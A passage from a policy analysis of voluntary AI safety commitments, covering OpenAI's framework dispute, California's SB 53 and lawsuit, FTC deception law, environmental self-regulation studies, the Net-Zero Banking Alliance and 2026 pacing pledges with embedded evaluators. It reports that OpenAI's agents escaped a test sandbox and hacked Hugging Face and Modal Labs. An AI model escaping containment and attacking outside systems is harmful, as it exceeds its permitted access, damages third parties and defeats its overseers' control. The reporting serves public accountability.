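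OpenAI also admitted in the same document that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It had listed this ability as still under research when it introduced the current framework in 2025. OpenAI therefore exempted the model based on a condition it could not yet measure well.

OpenAI reports in the system card that testers at a US government centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the model failed every challenge in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework requires. So if the stricter reading is correct, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it had met the requirement anyway.

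Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. This seems right, whatever OpenAI originally intended, because a company that can decide afterwards what its promise meant can always decide in its own favour. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework that way.

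The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public finding has followed. The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's models, which had reportedly worked independently for days, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). These later models may well have had the autonomy that OpenAI's reading of the framework required, but this doesn't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had it in February.

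SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that the law requires reports only of incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

### When a broken promise is deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers, even if no AI law applies. The usual test is whether the company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a material matter, meaning one likely to affect the consumer's choices.

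Four days after the White House announced its commitments in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them on this basis. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The article argued that some of the AI promises, such as those to test models and report their limitations, were specific enough to enforce immediately. It conceded that words like "prioritizing" gave companies leeway, but noted that the FTC judges promises by the overall impression they give an ordinary consumer, not by how a contract lawyer would read them.

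Most of the FTC's privacy cases end in a settlement. Typically the company agrees to an order not to repeat the deception, and pays a fine only if it later breaks the order. The main penalty for a first broken promise may be years of supervision. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about privacy while already under such an order.

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned companies' claims about what their products could do. In comments to the agency, Sayyed (2026) lists DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado as recent examples of companies it accused of misrepresenting their AI's performance. Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, settled in April 2025. None of the four cases involved a pledge to prevent catastrophic harm. The agency has also warned AI companies to keep their commitments to customers "regardless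 of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, but that warning mainly concerned customers' data. In *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025), FTC staff described speculation about human extinction as "well beyond" the agency's immediate concerns.

Deception law would also be a poor fit for many of the broken promises described so far. Few people choose a chatbot because of how much computing power its maker gives to alignment research, so the FTC might struggle to show that OpenAI's promise to give it a fifth was material. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment and explained why, which makes it harder to argue that the company misled its customers afterwards. The easiest case to prove would be a false statement about the present, such as a claim to have tested a model when nobody had.

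California is now suing OpenAI over statements of roughly that kind. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of having "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that the models were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

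California makes two claims against OpenAI, one under its general law against unfair competition and one for public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The court has not yet ruled. If the state wins on deception, companies will have reason to describe their safeguards more carefully, including in documents they regard as voluntary.

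### Whether companies deliver more or promise less

When a law punishes broken promises, a company can avoid punishment by keeping its promises or by promising less. Its incentive to do either depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it.

| Law | What it holds a company to | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal duties, which it can meet through the code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
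| SB 53 (California) | Its own framework and its statements about compliance | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Its own safety plan | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FTC Act | Statements that could mislead consumers | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |

A developer just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million, the law's maximum fine per violation, in about 17 and a half hours. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent equals about 11 days' revenue. A single California fine is therefore unlikely to deter a company from releasing a valuable model early, although several violations would add up and an investigation would bring bad publicity. The low fine also gives companies little reason to rewrite their promises, so SB 53 may have little effect on what companies promise or whether they keep those promises.

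Some evidence suggests that legal duties get a response where informal pressure didn't. The AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had stayed away from its informal talks, and these companies now risk a fine if they give misleading answers. OpenAI publicly defended its reading of its framework within days of the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas it had not answered Fortune's questions about its promise of computing power. But a prompt legal defence doesn't mean better safeguards, and it isn't yet clear how many of the 30-plus companies have published the missing summaries.

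OpenAI's reply is also the clearest sign that making a promise enforceable can narrow it. The company said future versions of its framework would state explicitly that the disputed safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy. It considers this a clarification, but anyone who read the old text as covering every High-risk model will see a weaker commitment. California's legislators cut the proposed penalty by 90% before the law took effect, and KQED reports that they softened the bill to overcome industry resistance.

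The wider retreat from pause commitments is harder to attribute to law. The four leading developers that had weakened their pause commitments by the summer of 2026 were all subject to the AI Act. But Google and xAI had made their frameworks vaguer before either California or the Commission could penalise them, and Anthropic blamed competition. A fair test would compare companies that the laws cover with similar companies that they don't, but few similar companies fall outside the laws because nearly every frontier developer wants customers in both California and Europe.

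Legislators can limit the incentive to promise less by setting some of the requirements themselves. The AI Act requires providers of advanced models to address severe risks, whatever they have promised. SB 53 sets the timing of model reports but leaves most of a framework's substance to the company. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. Such a rule would also bind OpenAI's rivals, including any that had never promised to monitor their models.

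## What older voluntary programmes show about broken promises and departures

The effect of voluntary promises is easier to measure in environmental programmes than in AI safety. Some environmental programmes have lasted for decades and have hundreds of members, which can be compared with many similar companies that never joined. Governments or investors collect figures on what the companies emit. Few companies resemble the frontier AI developers closely enough to show what those developers would have done without their promises.

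### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set themselves targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from the records of CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures, and kept only those that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 per cent.

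The companies reported their own progress to CDP each year, and the researchers classed the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | What the company reported | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Met | It had reached the target | 633 (60.8%) |
| Missed | It was still reporting on the target in the final year and had not reached it | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | It stopped reporting on the target before the final year, without having reached it | 320 (30.7%) |

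For every company that told CDP it had missed its target, between three and four stopped mentioning theirs. The true number that stopped may be higher, because the researchers counted a company with two targets as having met them if it reached one and stopped reporting on the other. They also left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

Jiang and colleagues think some companies quietly dropped targets they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with more ambitious ones for later years, so a target that disappears is not necessarily a broken promise. For companies that had dropped a target to cut their total emissions, the researchers used later emissions figures to work out that 63.2 per cent would have missed it. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200 more would have missed, and the overall failure rate would be 28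 per cent instead of 8.5.

The number of reported failures can be misleading. In the energy sector, only two companies reported missing a target, but about 39 per cent of companies had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any industry.

Companies with harder targets were no more likely to miss them, so excessive ambition is an unlikely explanation for missed targets. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 per cent of them happened in 2020.

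### Who noticed

Only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets received press coverage for it, and all three had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found such reports for 78 of the 88. A third of these reports acknowledged the failure, and 16 used plain words such as "missed" or "failed". Twelve companies issued press releases about meeting their targets, but no company issued one about missing a target.

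The researchers also found no significant unusual share price movements over the three days around each disclosure. Shareholders did not file more environmental proposals at companies that had missed their targets, and these companies' environmental ratings did not fall significantly compared with those of companies that had met theirs. The one exception was that MSCI, a ratings provider, gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

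Yet companies' environmental ratings had risen and their press coverage had become more favourable after they announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from setting a target and face almost no consequences for missing it.

Two of the three failures that reached the press seem to have had consequences. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6 and 4 per cent relative to what the researchers expected, over roughly two weeks of trading around the articles, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the articles caused these effects. But if they did, investors penalised companies that had been honest about failing but not those that had said nothing. AI companies have a similar incentive to stay quiet, because a promise withdrawn openly, like Anthropic's pause commitment, is easier to criticise than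 one dropped without a clear explanation, like xAI's capability thresholds.

Publicity may also help before a deadline arrives. Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose emissions received heavy press coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them silently. Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon had a lower success rate, because more of their targets disappeared. The researchers suggest that these companies may have been under more pressure to succeed, which made dropping a target more attractive than missing it. Companies elsewhere may also have reported successes they hadn't achieved. If the first explanation is right, laws such as California's SB 53 could encourage companies to withdraw their promises, because they penalise broken promises but not openly withdrawn ones.

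Companies have continued to set climate targets. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets later than others tended to have worse environmental records. The researchers think some of these companies may have seen that nobody was checking and made promises they did not intend to keep.

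### Responsible Care: joining without improving

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered when their rivals were careless.

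The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt from 1989. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but these prescribed procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. As King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

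Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked without sanctions. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law has required from factories since 1987, whether or not the factories belong to a trade association. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 companies were members at any time, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

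King and Lenox weighted each factory's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple total would have treated all chemicals as equally dangerous. They based the weights on how much of each chemical a company could spill before it had to take emergency action. That amount was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. To avoid making large factories look bad because of their size, they then calculated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each one by how far it was above or below that level.

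The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which makes sense because the industry's reputation mattered more to them. They also polluted more than other companies of the same size and type. King and Lenox expected this, since a heavy polluter has more to learn from other members and more to gain from a respectable label.

In the main analysis, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members after joining. A second analysis controlled for lasting differences between companies and found no significant effect. It relied heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, but they were more confident that it had not made them better.

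The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. An association that published only its members' totals could have presented this as a success. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew campaigners' attention to them, while members continued at about their previous rate. Members may also have appeared dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully, although this would not explain the second analysis if their reporting habits stayed the same.

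Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve a problem that King and Lenox had left open. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join the programme, members' slow improvement may reflect who joined rather than what membership did. They therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to a particular factory. For instance, if local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, but that pressure does not directly affect emissions from its Louisiana plant. Comparing factories like the one in Louisiana with similar factories whose owners had less reason to join gives a better estimate of the programme's effect.

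Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent relative to comparable plants, enough to cancel more than a year of the industry's normal progress. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that their final paper, published in 2013, concluded that joining had made members' environmental performance worse.

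Responsible Care may have done better on accidents, the problem that had prompted it. A study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, summarised by Li and colleagues, found that members had fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. Companies had their own reasons to prevent accidents, because an accident at one factory destroyed the owner's property and could bring strict regulation on the whole industry. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010, the benefit had disappeared. Either the effect was limited to the early years or the rest of the industry had caught up.

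### What outside certification changed

Members could not easily show the public that they were following the codes. In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required companies to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced peer reviews, in which companies examined one another's procedures. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

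In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. According to Quality Digest, some members objected that management systems had not been shown to improve performance and that nobody wanted another audit, but most expected certification to help. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete a first round of certification by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

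Third-party certification, which resembles the remedy that critics of AI companies ask for, had no measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' factories with others in the industry before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification made no statistically detectable difference to emissions. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,460 facilities. They had suggested that certification might still work for pollution, citing an early draft on the subject, but the published study did not support this.

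The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified a company's management practices, such as whether it set goals and reviewed its progress, rather than its emissions. A company could therefore pass while its emissions stayed the same. Li and colleagues add that government regulation had caught up with the programme by 2002. The auditors may therefore have been checking for things the law already required.

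Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives a more favourable account of the change. Citing a federal report, King says his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Their study may well have encouraged the association to bring in auditors, but the later evidence on emissions and accidents does not show that the auditors delivered what the programme had promised.

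The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. The reduction would be little evidence that the programme works if non-members had cut their emissions by more over the same period, and in the 1990s non-members did improve faster.

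### Programmes with and without monitoring

Responsible Care is one programme in one country, and studies of others have reached mixed conclusions, even about the same programme. Li and colleagues list four studies that found that the US government's 33/50 scheme, launched in 1991, reduced toxic pollution, and three that found little or no benefit.

Reviews that pool many studies suggest that a programme's rules explain some of the disagreement. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies covering more than 30,000 companies, Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reported. Companies outside the programmes did 7.7 per cent better on environmental performance than participants, and 24 per cent better than participants that monitored themselves. Self-monitoring may attract companies that want the label without doing the work, so the larger gap doesn't prove that self-monitoring causes poor performance.

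A larger review, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that participants' environmental and financial results depended on how rigorous a programme's internal rules were. This fits the theory better than a general claim that voluntary programmes work or fail.

The best evidence for independent verification comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental effects. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records, which improved further after adopting it. Responsible Care, by contrast, had attracted companies with worse records.

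ISO 14001 did better than certification under Responsible Care, although both certify management systems. The reason is not obvious, but one difference is that a factory had to pass an audit before it could claim the ISO certificate, which gave careful companies a way to stand out. Responsible Care required all its members to be audited after they had already belonged for years. Audits may therefore do more by screening who joins a programme than by changing how existing members behave.

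Strong checking is little use if the standard is weak. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compared the rules of more than 400 programmes, points out that a programme with an easy standard can claim to improve its members as much as a demanding one does. It also notes that companies can shirk a strict standard if nobody enforces it.

Even successful programmes have modest effects. Resources' *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, written by researchers who studied several of them, estimates that they probably reduce pollution by no more than 5 per cent compared with what would have happened otherwise. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, also found small effects, which depended on the threat of regulation and pressure from local communities. Much of the research is too weak to support a firm conclusion. *The Evidence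 Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 relevant studies of schemes that certify goods as sustainable. Only 14 used credible methods, and six of those found a benefit.

The American nuclear industry offers the most encouraging comparison. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's safety. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the government regulator. It had done so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" because its presence made the industry's own inspectors harder to ignore.

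It also helped that there were fewer nuclear companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. Trade associations are poorly placed to impose penalties themselves, partly because antitrust law often limits how far rivals may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

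### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021 to 2025

Few members left Responsible Care, and those that left were similar to those that stayed. King and Lenox found no sign that cleaner companies were leaving to protect their reputations. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, by contrast, lost most of its largest members within a year.

The finance arm of the UN Environment Programme launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed through lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set their own interim targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining. By 2024 the alliance had more than 140 members, including the six largest American banks.

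US Republican politicians argued that the banks were colluding to deny financing to oil, gas and coal companies, which could violate antitrust law. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six American members. The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee later investigated what it called a "climate cartel". In November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. The lawsuit did not name the banks, but it showed that states were willing to take the argument to court.

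Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December 2024, nine days after Texas sued.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave, then Canada's six largest banks |
| February and March 2025 | Macquarie of Australia leaves, then several large Japanese banks |
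| April 2025 | The remaining members vote to loosen the terms |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance suspends its activities and asks members to vote on its future |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes |

Before the April vote, members had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The new terms allowed them to aim for well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. The alliance hoped this weaker commitment would keep existing members and attract new ones, but three of Europe's largest banks left within four months.

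Loosening the alliance's terms could help only banks that found the old ones too demanding. It did little for banks worried about antitrust claims, because their exposure came from belonging to a group of competitors with a common climate goal. A bank could remove that exposure by leaving and still keep its own targets, so leaving did not in itself mean breaking its climate commitments. Most of the American banks said they would continue their climate work. But a bank that had left could drop its targets without answering to the alliance, as Wells Fargo did in February 2025, when it abandoned its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050.

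In August the alliance proposed to replace membership with published guidance that any bank could use. Those who voted chose this option, and the alliance closed at once, leaving its guidance online for banks to follow without promising anything.

### Whether the first departures caused the later ones

All six American banks left within 33 days. This could have been a cascade, in which each departure made the next more likely, or the banks could have been responding separately to the same pressure. They had all received the same demands from the same attorneys general and faced the same incoming administration.

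The timing suggests that the election mattered, because the banks stayed through two years of investigations and then left together once the political climate changed. But the two explanations can reinforce each other. The six banks shared the attention that the investigations attracted, so each departure increased the pressure on those that remained, and the last American member would have attracted all of it.

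The later departures are stronger evidence of a cascade. Barclays said it left because most of the world's large banks had already gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. But a company may prefer to give that reason than to admit that it fears American politicians, and Barclays has a large business in the United States, as do HSBC, UBS and the Canadian banks. American banks left first, followed by Canadian, Japanese and then British and Swiss ones, which is roughly the order that either a cascade or political pressure would predict.

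Many large eurozone banks stayed until the end, which suggests that other banks' departures alone were not enough to drive members out. Political pressure probably started the exits, and the loss of the American banks then made membership less valuable to others with business in the United States. The order of events alone does not show how much each contributed.

The alliance also differed from the coalition of six laboratories, which stopped shrinking at three members. Membership of the alliance seems to have lost value as others left, which is closer to an assurance game. A bank gained respectability and political cover from belonging to a large group, and a small group could offer neither. Such a coalition can grow quickly, as the alliance did, but also shrink quickly when a few prominent members leave.

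### What predicts delivery, and how AI differs

King's account for Tuck identifies several features of effective programmes. An outside body, such as a regulator or a campaign group, can put pressure on members that fail to comply. Someone impartial, often a third party, judges compliance, and members have a forum for revising the rules as circumstances change. The results of Responsible Care suggest that the judge should also measure the outcome the programme exists to improve. The emissions study suggests that someone should keep a list of every promise and its deadline, because a journalist who waits for companies to announce their failures will miss most of them.

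Such a list is easy to keep because there are few frontier AI developers, as METR's index of safety frameworks shows. Having few companies also helped the nuclear industry's inspectors. But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and they have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, which could shut down a plant after a bad inspection report from the industry's own association.

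A small group makes it harder to measure whether a programme works. Researchers can sometimes detect a difference of a few per cent across thousands of factories, but they could not detect an effect as small as 5 per cent among the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. Losing one company would also matter more than it did in banking, where the alliance still had more than 100 members after the American banks had left.

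AI also changes faster than these programmes did. Responsible Care took 13 years to decide on outside certification and another three to make it compulsory. King and Lenox used ten years of data to judge the programme, and most studies of certification appeared after members had been through two rounds of it. An equally slow evaluation of an AI commitment would probably cover models no longer in use and a text the company had since replaced, as Anthropic repeatedly did with its safety policy in 2026.

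The hardest difference to overcome is in measurement. A pound of arsenic is the same at every factory, and the law made both members and non-members report how much they released. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no agreed unit for the risk a model poses, and a developer can avoid catastrophe through luck as well as care. Outsiders could still count some useful things, such as the days testers had with a model before its release or a company's serious incidents per year. But comparing signatories with other developers requires figures from both, and a voluntary pledge can produce them only from signatories.

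## The 2026 pledges to slow down, and when rival labs would keep them

No company in these older programmes was asked to improve its products more slowly. In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began asking for such a slowdown.

In late July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), so a company whose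 chief executive had signed could keep developing AI as fast as before without breaking any promise.

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. On 21 July it revealed that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face and had also hacked into another company, Modal Labs. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, so a company can stop alone when it has a strong enough reason. But OpenAI was responding to a failure in its own systems, and a company can stop to repair those while still intending to return to full speed. To keep a pledge to slow down, a company has to hold back when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

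### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, less than seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could speed up progress further, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents might do without instructions. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not propose a halt, but he thought that an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

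The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
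3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, which may make a slowdown easier to verify but does not make anyone slow down. The other two steps would limit speed, but Anthropic cannot carry them out alone. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he considered the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

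### Endorsements and undertakings

Several rivals responded within days. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and wrote of the evaluators that "we will do the same", in a post reproduced by Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that others in the industry thought companies should improve their engineering instead of slowing down.

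| Who | What they said | What they undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | The US government should help develop tools for pacing | Nothing |
| Amodei | The industry must slow down | Admit evaluators to Anthropic permanently |
| Altman | Agreed on pacing | Admit evaluators to OpenAI |
| Musk | Agreed | Nothing |
| Hassabis | Agreed on the direction | Nothing |

None of these statements commits a company to a speed limit. Musk's later remark also differs from Amodei's proposal, because a company that withholds its models while continuing its research may reach dangerous capabilities just as quickly.

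Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a stricter test for such statements. They ask for a named person who is responsible for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that the organisation has used or tested. Altman's post had none of these, although he promised more details "soon".

The companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and development. Investors who paid for that capacity expect the companies to use it.

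### What the two companies had delivered by December

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The choice was awkward because Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic would also pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

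On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that keeps the index of safety frameworks. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

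Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. thezvi welcomed all four choices but argued that the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised.

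| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
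| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of evaluators in Amodei's plan. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

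Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said the company was retreating from that pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. Dismissed employees have reasons to be critical, but the published terms show the short contracts and limited access.

By December, Anthropic had given one evaluator access on terms close to those it promised, although it is too early to know whether the access will be permanent. OpenAI had partly kept its promise. Both companies still choose their own evaluators, who can issue warnings but cannot stop a training run.

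Meanwhile, Amodei had turned to legislation. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI laws and listed voluntary actions Anthropic had taken towards them.

### A model of two companies that can race or wait

Twelve days after Amodei's first essay, Fudenberg and Koh published their model of when two companies would slow down without being forced to. In the model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds one unit.

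Safety also improves at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. This represents progress in alignment research and in society's readiness. Both companies face a risk of disaster only when the more capable one is above the safety line, and the risk may grow the further above it is. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

In the meantime, each unit of a company's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β, so both earn more if they advance together. The companies discount future profits at a rate *r*.

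Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a company that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race to some distance above the safety line, but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the companies are level and on the safety line, both advance only as fast as safety does.

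This example uses invented numbers to compare the patterns. Let α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, so α − β = 0.2. Let *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3 a year, and let the risk of disaster have a constant rate *h* whenever the leader is above the line. Both companies start exactly on the line.

If they pace together, they face no risk and their profits grow at half of 0.2, or 0.1 a year. The value of this to each company, measured in years of its current profit, is

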